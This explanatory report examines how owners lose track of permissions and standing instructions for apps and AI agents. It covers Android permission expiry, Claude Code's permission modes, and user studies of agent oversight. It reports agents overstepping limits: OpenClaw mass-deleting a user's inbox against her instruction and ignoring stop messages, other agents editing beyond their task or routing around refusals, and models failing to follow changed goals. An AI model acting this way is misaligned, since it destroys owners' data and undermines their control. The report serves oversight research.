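A permission that expires ends even if nobody reads a message about it. Since Android 11, the system has withdrawn an app's permissions to use things such as location or contacts if the owner has not used the app for "a few months". Bitdefender's *Google Prepares to Reset App Permissions on Billions of Devices* describes how Google extended this to phones running Android 6 or later from December 2021. Google told The Register (2021) that it was deliberately vague about the period so that nobody could game it. Billauer.co.il's *Android 12* reports that the period was set to 90 days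 on the writer's own phone.

Android 12 also puts unused apps into hibernation, which stops them from running in the background or receiving push notifications. The phone notifies the owner which apps are hibernating. That is better than a car that silently erases its set speed, but in both cases something the owner set up no longer works. The billauer.co.il writer objected to having to opt out separately for every app, and he could not find a way to switch the feature off.

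Measurements of how well expiry works are scarce. Google's *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* describes a feature that withdraws a website's permission to send notifications if the site sends many and the user rarely responds. Google says its tests greatly reduced the overload with only a minimal drop in clicks, which suggests that people lost few notifications they wanted, but it gives no numbers. No comparable result seems to be public for Android's removal of app permissions. *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023) asked developers and phone users about permissions, and none mentioned the automatic checks. Expiry can protect people who have never heard of it, but they are also the most likely to be puzzled when an app stops working.

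Balash and colleagues suggested that apps' access to Google accounts should expire too, either when the account owner has not used the app recently or when the app has not recently contacted Google. An abandoned app that copies the owner's contacts every night would lose its access under the first rule but keep it under the second. One participant wanted the page to show both dates for this reason.

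*OAuthHub* (2026) describes a prototype that could supply some of this information. The prototype logs the time, app and type of action for each request, and lets users withdraw permissions in one place or limit when and how often apps may use their data. Its screens are meant to show that such a tool is feasible, and are not evidence that people would read the log.

### From apps to agents

Letting unused permissions expire would do little to control an email agent, which may use its permissions every day without its owner thinking about them. The woman with the evening class would have kept her assistant's permission to reply for as long as it was answering her mail. A time limit that ran from her last confirmation would work better if it were short enough. If her instruction about Thursdays had lapsed after six months, it would have ended in September, before her sister's invitation. But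 59 percent of Balash's participants preferred to reapprove apps once a year, and on that schedule she would not have been reminded of the instruction until the following March.

Just over half of the participants also wanted an app to ask for approval every time it used the account. This may not protect them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who had set a simulated agent to ask first still approved two-thirds of the requests that went beyond its task.

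The finding about unopened lists probably applies to agents, since it concerns the owner's attention and has little to do with the kind of software. The user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people also give agents too much access. Old permissions can take effect again, too. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found that when a user reopened an earlier session of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, the session still had its file permissions.

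A count of uses will be less informative for an agent than for a weather app. Someone who reads that a weather app has checked her location thousands of times knows roughly what it did each time. If the woman read that her assistant had sent 212 replies since March, she would still not know that it had turned down her sister.

Balash and colleagues asked people what they remembered and what they intended to remove, and Almuhimedi and colleagues recorded which permissions people restricted. Neither study measured whether an app later did something the user did not expect, so neither can show whether people blocked the apps that would have caused trouble.

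Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, came closer to measuring surprise. They modified Android to record when apps used protected data, and ran a field study with 36 people to find out how often apps did this when users didn't expect it. Balash and colleagues report that 80 percent of these users wanted to deny at least one permission. But the surprise was about data that apps had already used, and people learned of that use from researchers. None of these studies tested whether reminding people of an old permission would have prepared them for an action that software later took in their name.

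## An email agent that deleted its owner's messages

In late February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted on X that her email agent had begun mass-deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting (Krebs on Security, 2026). The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on its owner's computer and can execute commands, change files and send messages. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the post had close to 10 million views.

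### Three minutes of telling it to stop

Yue had tried the agent for weeks on a "toy" inbox, where it worked well. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she asked it to look at her personal inbox too. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, she wrote that she had told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to".

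Yue found out from her phone that the agent had gone ahead. It was posting the commands it ran to their chat, and Willison describes her screenshot of them. One command included a note about trashing everything older than 15 February that was not already on the agent's "keep list". Another note read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop and not do anything, and at 6:03 she typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The commands kept coming, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed all the processes on it.

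She noticed the stream of commands while some of her mail could still be saved, but only because she was looking at her phone. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, found that many early users of such agents were checking logs and stepping in before things went wrong. This works, but it takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to free.

In several accounts, the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, described it that way on the main stage of a technology conference in Barcelona, according to Ahmed. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes a message the agent sent Yue afterwards, which gave the total as hundreds of emails trashed or archived. Hundreds is the safer figure, although a language model's description of its earlier actions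 is not reliable either.

Yue's messages may have failed because they were longer than the single word "stop". According to a reply on X quoted by PC Gamer, OpenClaw aborts its work when the user sends that word on its own. The release notes for version 2026.2.24 list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which Yue had typed, as new phrases that halt the agent, even when followed by exclamation marks (OpenClaw, 2026). A stop phrase must still be the whole message, so it may not work if the user adds an explanation. The text editors in Norman's collection had a similar problem, since the same typing could count as text or as a command.

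The public evidence comes almost entirely from Yue's posts and screenshots. PC Gamer's reporter found it odd that she never tried the plain word, and raised the possibility that the story was not real. But people in a hurry rarely type the exact word a program requires, and she had little to gain from a story in which she made what she called a "rookie mistake".

### How an instruction can drop out

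Yue blamed "compaction", the shortening of the agent's conversation history. She wrote that her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction as a result.

A language model keeps no memory of a task between steps. At each step, the program running the model sends it text, which it uses to produce the next step. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*, which describes a different agent, says the window must hold the standing instructions, the descriptions of the agent's tools, and the whole message history, including the result of every command. An email that an agent reads therefore takes up room in the same window as the owner's instructions.

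Suppose the context window holds 200,000 tokens and each email takes up 500. A toy inbox of 40 emails needs 20,000 tokens, which fits. A real inbox of 2,000 emails needs a million, so the program must shorten the history several times before the agent has read everything. A trial on the small inbox would not show what happens when the history is shortened.

OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that as the context window fills, the program replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary and keeps the most recent messages intact. From then on, the model works from the summary and those recent messages. The steps below show what happens to an instruction that the owner gave in the chat.

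| Stage | Conversation the model works from | Is "don't action until I tell you to" in it? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner gives the instruction | Her message | Yes |
| The agent has read several hundred emails | Her message and all the emails | Yes |
| The program has shortened the history | A summary and the latest messages | Only if the summary includes it |
| The program has shortened it again | A new summary and the latest messages | Only if it survived both times |

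A sensible summary can cover the job, the progress and the next step but still leave out the important part, which is the condition. Here is an invented example: "The user is clearing old mail from this inbox. The keep list has 38 messages so far. Continue with the older ones." A model that receives this summary has no sign that anything is missing.

Instructions are safer in a separate memory file. Tom's Hardware notes that the contents of OpenClaw's memory file effectively survive compaction, but Yue had given her instruction in the chat. A later edition of OpenClaw's *Compaction* says that the program reminds the agent to save important notes to memory files before it shortens the history. This helps if the agent recognises that the instruction is important, but otherwise the instruction can be left out of the notes for the same reason that it was left out of the summary.

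### Whether compaction was to blame

Yue's explanation fits what happened. The agent worked correctly for weeks on a small inbox and failed on a large one. The "keep list" in its commands suggests that it still had the results of its sorting, and so had kept the task but lost the condition attached to it. A summary could easily cause this.

The agent's own account suggests otherwise. After killing the processes, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction not to act until she approved. According to The Daily Star, its answer began, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." If that were accurate, the agent would have had the instruction all along and disregarded it.

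But her question contained the instruction, so a model that had lost all trace of it could have produced the same apology just from reading the question. The original message may also have been available to the agent again by then, since OpenClaw keeps the full history on disk and shortens only what it sends to the model. The answer is therefore poor evidence of what the model was receiving at six o'clock.

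Another possible cause is an instruction telling the agent to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when someone on X suggested this, Yue replied that she had gone through the agent's files beforehand and deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find. She wrote that she might have missed one, and that she had not yet figured that part out. If she did miss one, this was partly an ordinary case of an owner not knowing about a stored setting, and a single list of all the agent's instructions would have helped her find it.

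Compaction is the most likely explanation, but it is unproven. The summary the agent was working from would be strong evidence, but the posts that the press quoted do not include it. Crawford called for an audit that could trace an agent's failure from start to finish. Such an audit would need to keep every shortened version of the history as well as the conversation the user saw.

### The machine forgot and the owner remembered

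If Yue's explanation is right, she remembered her instruction but the agent lost it. This is the reverse of Degani's exit-ramp case, in which the driver forgot the 40 mph setting that the car had kept. Yue was like an operator who is sure of a setting that someone else has since changed, except that nobody had changed it on purpose.

The Prius that apparently erased its set speed also lost a setting, but it merely slowed down. Yue's instruction was a restriction, so when it was lost, the agent still had its task but one less limit on how to do it. Designers can therefore let some settings lapse fairly safely, but losing a restriction lets the machine do more than its owner intended.

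Reminding Yue of her instruction would have been useless, and a panel reading "Ask before deleting: yes" might have reassured her when she had reason to worry. OpenClaw's full history still contained her message, so a panel that drew on it would have displayed the instruction correctly while the model worked from a summary that left it out. In Dubai, too, the altitude window probably showed the correct 4,000 feet while the flight director held the aircraft near the ground.

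To help here, a panel has to show what the model will receive at its next step. Some products do part of this. OpenClaw can show a notice when it shortens the history, and its status command shows how many times it has done so. Yue could have learned from that count that something might be missing, but not what. Docker's agent lets the user read the latest summary word for word, which is better, but the user still has to notice that a sentence is missing. The students in Ahn and colleagues' simulator had trouble even when a familiar "Set 50 km/h" disappeared from a dashboard.

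The program could do this checking itself by keeping a list of the owner's restrictions, comparing each new summary with the list, and reporting "your instruction to ask first is no longer in use". A program that can detect the missing instruction can also put it back, which protects an owner who is not looking at the panel. The report would then matter mainly when the repair fails.

### Students who expected the agent to ask

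Yue had told her agent to ask before acting. Most new users have probably not thought about whether an agent will do so. In *Assistant or Actor*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) watched 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. All of them had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. The agent could access folders of invented documents and a test email account, and the version they used sent emails and wrote files without showing them to the user first.

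After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven measures and wrote down what seemed most confusing or risky. The table gives the average ratings for three of the measures.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
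| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Although the task was to send an email, they had not expected this, apparently because they took "send" to mean something closer to "get it ready to send". One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the message once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for someone to review it.

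When the students asked for a schedule, the agent also saved one as a file in their folder. Eight of the 20 wrote that this had surprised them, and one complained that the agent had not mentioned creating the file. Another wrote after the session that "it was scary to see it send out emails on my behalf" and change files without permission. Before the session, 15 of the 20 had listed security and unintended actions among their worries, but this general wariness did not prepare them for what the agent specifically did.

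Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction "delegation regret", which is regret that the agent acted without authorisation, not that it made an error. They distinguish this from automation surprise, which they take to involve confusion about what the machine did or why. The distinction is useful, but the students also rated the email as the least successful of the five tasks, so some of their unease may have been about its quality rather than the lack of authorisation.

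They also argue that people object to irreversible actions that others can see, more than to high stakes. They point out that checking the assignment caused little concern even though it carried the highest stakes. But the agent only identified the right file and did not submit it, so the student still had the final say. The researchers accept that the two tasks differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Every student also did the tasks in the same order, with the email second.

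The students had never known the setting, like the driver of a borrowed car. Each session lasted about 45 minutes, which was too short for anyone to forget a setting. A line on the screen reading "sends email without asking" might have prepared them if it had appeared before they typed their request. When asked what they wanted, 15 of the 20 students chose better previews before actions and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts.

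Pochampally and colleagues sketched an interface in which the agent logs harmless steps, shows its planned actions, and waits for approval before any step it cannot undo. They have not yet tested it. Previews work less well when the owner is out, because the agent must either wait for her or go ahead without her. People who do see a request may also approve it too readily, as Yan's participants did.

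### Instructions that stay but are not followed

A cruise control set to 40 will hold 40 unless something breaks. An instruction to a language model is less dependable, because it is part of the text from which the model produces its next step and makes some actions much more likely than others without ruling any out. The agent can therefore fail to follow an instruction even when it has that instruction and a panel displays it accurately.

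If the agent's apology to Yue was accurate, that is what happened in her case. Or suppose a developer tells an agent to keep some code private and, hours into a long job, the agent posts part of it on a public website. A panel could show the instruction correctly throughout. The developer would know from the panel what the agent was supposed to do, but would need test results to judge whether the agent would do it.

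Even rare lapses matter in long tasks. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system that gets 95 percent of individual steps right "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If errors are independent, it completes all 20 correctly only about 36 percent of the time. On the same assumption, an agent that followed "ask first" for 99.9 percent of emails would have about a 39 percent chance of breaking the rule at least once in an inbox of 500. Real lapses are unlikely to be independent, though. Once Yue's agent began deleting messages without approval, it continued until it had deleted hundreds.

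A display could account for this by showing the agent's record next to the instruction, for example "ask before deleting: followed 480 times out of 481". That record would have looked perfect after Yue's weeks with the toy inbox, so a useful figure would need to come from work similar to the job at hand. Software outside the model can also enforce some rules by refusing to delete anything without the owner's approval, whatever the model's text contains.

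After the deletions, Yue's agent wrote a hard rule into its memory that it must show her the plan and get her explicit approval before acting. It also told her, "It won't happen again." The rule is now in a file that she can check, where compaction should not remove it. But she can't tell from the file whether the agent will follow the rule the next time it handles a very large inbox.

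## Permission settings in coding agents and desktop assistants

Besides instructions like the one Yue gave, some agents have rules that the surrounding software enforces whatever the model tries to do. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is a widely used example. If a developer asks it to fix a failing test, it can read and edit files and run commands on her computer. A permission mode and a list of rules determine how much of this it does without asking her.

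### A mode in view and rules in a dialog

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes six modes. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. "Accept edits" lets it create, change and delete files in its working folder without asking. In plan mode, it proposes changes but normally does not edit the code until the developer approves. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the developer. In "don't ask" mode, Claude Code refuses any action that would otherwise need the developer's approval, and in "bypass permissions" mode it skips almost all prompts and checks.

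A status bar shows the current mode, unlike in Degani's car, but the keys that change the mode sometimes do something else. Shift+Tab normally takes the developer out of plan mode. If the agent has just presented a plan for approval, pressing Shift+Tab approves it, and the agent starts editing. Anthropic describes a worse case in older versions, where the developer could attach a comment to her answer when the agent asked to edit a file. If she pressed Shift+Tab while typing the comment, Claude Code discarded it and approved the action for the rest of the session, presumably even if she was explaining a refusal.

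The developer can also save rules that allow particular actions, deny them, or make the agent ask first. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. If she denies every command for Amazon's cloud service but allows one that only lists files, the agent still cannot run that command. A rule's effect can also depend on the mode.

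| Saved rule | Manual | Auto | Don't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the command that runs the tests | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Allow every command | Runs, with some exceptions | Claude Code suspends the rule and the classifier reviews most commands | Runs, with some exceptions |
| Ask before publishing code | Asks | Asks | Refuses |
| Deny publishing code | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

A list of rules is therefore ambiguous without the mode, just as a set speed is without the engagement status. Claude Code keeps only the mode on screen. To see the rules, the developer types "/permissions", which opens a dialog listing every rule and the file it comes from. The file matters because teams can share rules as part of a project, so a newcomer may be working under a colleague's rules without knowing it. The developer can open the dialog while the agent is working, and any change applies from the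 agent's next action. But the developer has to remember to open it, and most of the Google users in Balash's survey rarely or never reviewed their list of apps.

The mode can also change between sessions without the developer doing anything. When auto mode was new, users had to switch it on, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. Since version 2.1.283, terminal sessions start in auto mode unless a setting selects another mode or auto mode is unavailable. A developer who learned the program when it asked before most actions, and who never saved a preference, may find it running commands on its own after an update. Claude Code shows a notice at the top of the session the first time, and after that only the words "auto mode on" in the status bar.

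### Approvals that outlast the session

When Claude Code asks to run a project's tests, the prompt shows a description, the command and up to four answers: yes, yes and stop asking about that command, yes and switch to auto mode, or no. If the developer chooses the second answer, Claude Code usually saves a rule for the whole repository (the project folder whose history the team tracks), and the rule applies to every later session there. But if she approves file edits in advance, that approval lasts only until the session ends.

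Claude Code offers to save a rule only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow, so the user can read it first. If the user approves a chain of commands, Claude Code may save up to five rules at once.

What comes back when she reopens an old session depends partly on how she does it, according to Anthropic.

| How the developer returns from a terminal | Permission mode |
|---|---|
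| Continues the latest session, or names one | The mode it was in, with some exceptions |
| Picks it from a list when starting the program | The mode a new session would have, unless it ended in plan mode |
| Switches to it from another session | The other session's mode, unless it ended in plan mode |
| Reopens a background session that is still running | The mode it is running in |

Suppose she left a session in "accept edits" on Friday. If she continues it on Monday, Claude Code will normally still edit files without asking. If she picks the same session from the list, it may start in auto mode. The status bar will show the correct mode either way, but she can rely on her memory of Friday's setting only in the first case.

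A goal that was active when the session ended also carries over, but its timer and turn count restart from zero, so she can't tell from the timer that she set the goal weeks ago. Unexpired scheduled tasks return as well. A conversation that Claude Code had shortened opens at a row labeled "Conversation compacted", so she can see that the agent is working from a summary.

Some settings take effect again without anyone reopening the session. Anthropic's *CLI reference* explains that if a user starts a background session with permission prompts off, the prompts stay off when the supervising program restarts the session.

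GitHub is stricter about one item in its Copilot toolkit, which developers can use to build agents with resumable sessions. According to GitHub's *Session persistence*, the toolkit never saves a developer's own keys for an AI service to disk, so she has to supply them again each time she resumes a session. This adds a step, as does a car that erases the set speed when the ignition is turned off. The keys give access to an AI model, though, and do not determine what the agent may do with it. Claude Code similarly does not carry over extra folders that the developer added for one session, whereas Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, kept its file permissions in the session that Michael and Roesner reopened.

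### Rules the software applies and requests the model reads

A language model cannot run a command itself. It proposes an action, and the program around it checks the action against the rules and the mode, then runs it, asks the user, or refuses. A deny rule takes effect during this check. Instructions in the chat or in CLAUDE.md, a file in which users write standing instructions for a project, only influence what the model proposes. According to Anthropic's documentation, such instructions do not change what Claude Code allows.

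Only an enforced rule resembles the set speed in cruise control, because someone who reads it can predict what the machine will do. A developer who sees a rule that denies a command can expect Claude Code to refuse it. If she sees "never publish code" in CLAUDE.md, she knows only that someone has asked the model not to publish code. She also has to consider the notes that Claude writes itself. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index to those notes at the start of every session.

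The resemblance has limits. A rule about a command matches the command's text, so a rule against publishing code may not block the same action written another way. A developer could read the rule correctly and still expect it to block more than it does. A deny rule is also more like a speed limiter than cruise control, because it only prevents actions and never starts them. Standing goals make an agent act, but software cannot enforce them the way it enforces a deny rule.

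In auto mode, Claude Code can enforce a restriction that the developer has only stated in conversation. If she types "don't push" (meaning "don't publish the code") or tells the agent to wait for her review, the classifier blocks matching actions until she lifts the restriction. The agent cannot lift it by deciding that she would now be satisfied. But Claude Code does not store the restriction as a rule. The classifier rereads it in the conversation at each check, and Anthropic warns that it can be lost when the program shortens the history. Yue believed her instruction disappeared this way. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule.

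Yan built another in-between design, for people who don't know the names of commands. The user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for everyday consequences such as deleting something. A language model labels the consequences of each of the agent's tools based on the tool's description, and ordinary software then applies the user's rules. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the system failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have stopped, and stopped 4 percent of those it should have let through. A panel reading "Never delete anything" would therefore show the user's choice accurately even though some tools could still delete things. Yan judged the labelling too unreliable to be a security boundary on its own.

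### Rules that hand the decision back

A user may choose a rule that decides nothing, even if the software applies it perfectly. In August 2026, Yan ran an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. Over one day, the assistant took 18 actions involving an inbox, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The participants' tasks required 11 of these actions, such as booking a ride for $35. The other seven overreached, for example by buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

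One group approved or refused every action. A second decided only on the actions that an AI model referred to them, including all seven overreaching ones. The third began by setting a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. In this group, five harmless actions outside the categories ran automatically. Yan fixed all the labels beforehand, so labelling errors could not affect the result.

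| | Approved every action | Model referred some actions | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about an overreaching action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

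The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked overreaching actions at a rate 20.1 percentage points lower than the first group (95 percent confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap with the second group was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, the "allow" rules let through 15, and participants personally approved the other 133.

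They may have said yes more often than people in the other groups partly because a participant who had chosen "never" for a category received no requests about it, so the remaining requests went to people who had been less strict. That cannot explain the whole gap. Even if every overreaching action that a rule settled is counted as a refusal, participants in this group approved 133 of 245, or 54 percent, which is still more than in either other group. Perhaps a request seemed safer because it came from a rule they had written themselves, but Yan did not ask for their reasons.

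Yan explains the weak rules by saying that people can state a preference without committing to it. Choosing "ask" postpones the decision to a moment when they may well say yes, though it sounds like a cautious compromise. The broad categories also contributed, because "never spend money" would have blocked the ride to the airport. But a "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreaching actions and nothing useful, and 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask" for it. These 23 set the rule without knowing what the assistant would ask to do, and 17 of them agreed when it asked to read their private messages.

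Some members of the third group joined after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar in the original random sample. No real money or messages were at stake, and the study took about 11 minutes. Participants had written their rules only minutes before the requests arrived, so the experiment provides little evidence about rules that people have forgotten. It does show that a person can know about a setting and still get little protection from it. All three groups also reported feeling in control, with no reliable difference between them.

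Yan suggests that, before people choose "ask", the screen could show example requests and an estimate of how often they would come. This would show people what the setting does as well as its name, but the experiment did not test it.

### What a high approval rate can hide

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) examines, among other questions, how people answer permission requests at work. It draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The paper cites a report that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission prompts.

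The 93 percent approval rate does not by itself prove that people have stopped reading, because attentive users will also approve most requests from an agent that mostly asks for sensible things. In Yan's first group, participants approved 94 percent of the required actions and 40 percent of the overreaching ones. Seven of the 18 actions overreached. If only one had, participants answering at the same rates would have approved about 91 percent of all requests. The approval rate for requests that deserve a refusal would be more revealing, but the 93 percent figure does not separate them.

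Salerno and colleagues found better evidence of fatigue when they surveyed and interviewed practitioners. Just under half of the survey respondents said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, and people may be reluctant to admit carelessness, so the true rate of carelessness may be higher. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

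A standing permission ends the interruptions, and Claude Code's prompts often offer one when the developer is tired of answering. If she chooses not to be asked again about running the tests, she also loses the only regular reminder that the agent runs them. The rule will still be there next year, and will allow whatever the test command does by then. Saving a rule to relieve approval fatigue can therefore create the kind of setting that Balash's participants had forgotten on their Google accounts. Neither Yan nor Salerno and colleagues measured how often people forget the rules they have saved for an agent.

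Developers can reduce the number of permission requests without giving the agent unrestricted permission. Some interviewees paid less attention to requests when the agent was working in a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can reach. In the survey, 82 percent said they were more likely to grant permission there. Paying less attention is reasonable if the sandbox really does limit the agent, because a carelessly approved request can then do less damage.

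### Seeing the work but not the settings

Practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can see. About three-quarters of the survey respondents said they review an agent's changes themselves, and two-thirds said they check its logs or the reasoning it displays. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent, whereas 73 percent of survey respondents claimed to understand their agents fully. The interviews are probably more reliable, because the two groups answered different kinds of questions and people tend to overrate their understanding.

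A developer who judges an agent by its output will discover a forgotten permission only after the agent has used it, much as some air crews learned about a mode from the aircraft's behaviour.

The interviews also showed that an agent's permissions can be broader than its task. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another gave an agent full permission and found that it had created extra files and rewritten the project's introductory document. Neither agent had broken a permission rule. A list of permissions would have shown that these changes were possible, but an owner who read it might well have expected the agent to stay within the task. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what it has been asked to do. A screen that did so might show "may edit: all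 projects" next to "asked to edit: the billing project", so the owner could easily see the difference before the agent started.

Refusals can be equally unclear. While debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, one interviewee turned down several requests. The agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and he could not tell whether it was still respecting the limits he had meant to set. He may have wanted to rule out a whole approach, but the permission prompt let him refuse only one step. Owners often do want the agent to look for another route, so Salerno and colleagues suggest letting people say which kind of refusal they mean.

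When asked what would help, 58 percent of survey respondents wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity and 56 percent wanted finer control over its permissions. One interviewee wanted a permanent place to see which permissions are active, much like cruise control's display of the set speed. But 42 percent admitted that they sometimes skip the agent's displayed reasoning because they are short of time, tired or overloaded with information, so people who want a record may still seldom read it.

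Salerno and colleagues recorded that wish but did not test such a display. Yan compared ways of making permission decisions, but did not compare participants with and without a panel of their agent's standing settings. Their studies therefore cannot show whether such a panel would prevent surprises.

### Predicting what the user would say

If people tire of answering permission requests and write rules that cover few cases, an assistant might learn to answer for them. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (November 2025) tested this with data from 203 people in the United States. Each imagined training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about whether it could share particular data, such as a calendar entry or a passport number. The choices were to share always, share this time, refuse this time or refuse always.

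A model trained on these answers predicted the participants' decisions with 85.1 percent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 94.4 percent counting only its most confident predictions, which left some decisions for the person to make. Without any record of a person's earlier choices, the model was 66.9 percent accurate, but just one to four of the person's earlier queries improved this noticeably.

At 85.1 percent accuracy, an assistant making 20 such decisions a day would get about three wrong. Even a correct prediction may lead to an unwise decision, because it only matches what the person would have said. Nearly all participants agreed at least once to share data that the task did not need. When they mistakenly thought such data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78 percent of the time.

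Participants did become more careful when the assistant made mistakes. In five of the 20 questions, it asked for data it didn't need. The share of participants who never chose "always share" was 17.2 percent for necessary data and 25.6 percent when the assistant also asked for unnecessary data. The share who never chose "never share" fell from 32 to 21.2 percent. Some people evidently noticed the errors, but every question also carried a warning that the assistant might collect the wrong data, which a busy person at home might not see.

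These participants were much more willing than Yan's to decide in advance. On average, they chose "always" or "never" for about 45 percent of the necessary data, whereas only 19 percent of the rules in Yan's experiment were "allow" or "never". One likely reason is that they were deciding about a particular item for a particular purpose, instead of everything private. For travel, they chose "always share" for 44 percent of requests involving the calendar but only 18 percent of those involving online file storage, where the assistant would find passport scans. The studies differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison, but the contrast supports Yan's suggestion that people would find narrower rules easier to commit to.

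An assistant that learns from past approvals can infer permissions that the user never knowingly gave. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and that a tool should not treat them as a lasting preference. If a developer approves every request on a Friday afternoon, for example, her assistant might stop asking on Monday. A list of the rules she had written would not include this new standing permission. To catch the mistake, she would need to see what the assistant had inferred, in words such as "shares your calendar with travel sites without asking", and be able to correct it.

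## How an agent deployment differs from a vehicle

A driver needs to know the set speed and whether cruise control is engaged to predict what it will do next. An agent's owner may need to know a dozen things, and no panel can show all of them accurately. But the owner has more time to read, because she isn't driving and the agent can wait.

| | Cruise control | Persistent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Number and form of settings | A speed, a following distance and an engagement status | Several goals in ordinary language, plus permissions, rules and notes |
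| Does the displayed value control behaviour? | Yes, unless something is broken | Yes for rules that software enforces, only partly for goals |
| How well does the setting predict the action? | Closely, if the driver knows what is ahead | Loosely, because many actions can serve one goal |
| Time between setting and effect | Usually minutes or hours | Up to months |
| Is the operator present? | Yes | Often not |
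| Who can change the setting? | Whoever is driving or, in some cars, a built-in device | The owner, colleagues, the maker, the agent itself and sometimes an intruder |
| Can anyone undo the action? | The driver can brake, but cannot reverse a crash | A draft, yes; a sent email or a deleted backup, often not |

### Goals are harder to show than speeds

A driver can read a set speed in a fraction of a second, but an agent's owner needs longer to read three goals and fourteen permissions. Each line added to a panel also takes attention away from the others. Salerno and colleagues concluded that more transparency does not always make oversight easier, and that toolmakers should make the important parts easier to find.

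A goal written in words does have one advantage over a number, since it can include its reason. The "110" on a dashboard doesn't show that the driver chose it for the motorway. If the email assistant's settings page had read "keep Thursday evenings free for the evening class", the woman could have seen after June that the setting was out of date, provided she looked.

A panel can also show a goal that the agent is not following, sometimes because the display is late to update. *Omo* (2026), a paper on returning to agents' work, includes a screen capture in which a label still reads "working" although the agent's terminal shows that the job is done.

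*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse mismatch. The researchers had language models manage a simulated share portfolio for 15 steps with the goal of maximising profit. They then changed the goal in the models' standing instructions to minimising emissions, without announcing the change in a message. The GPT and Gemini models they tested switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although the "thinking" version of Sonnet 4.5, which reasons at length before acting, did well.

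When an owner corrects a goal on a settings page, the page may show the new goal while the agent continues to pursue the old one. Emirates flight 231 may have had a similar problem, staying in a mode that an earlier altitude setting had triggered.

In another test, a weaker model ran the portfolio for 30 steps and drifted from its goal before a newer model took over. The newer models had all kept to the goal when they ran the portfolio from the start, but several continued the drift they inherited. An owner could create this situation by upgrading her agent to a newer model and keeping its history. In a version where the goal changed partway through, some models put each new budget into the right shares but did not sell the shares held for the old goal. Someone who checked only the latest purchases would have thought the agent had fully adopted the new goal.

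These were simulations, and newer, improved models have since replaced the ones tested. *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier study of goal drift, found that every agent it evaluated tended to drift more in long tasks with pressure towards another goal.

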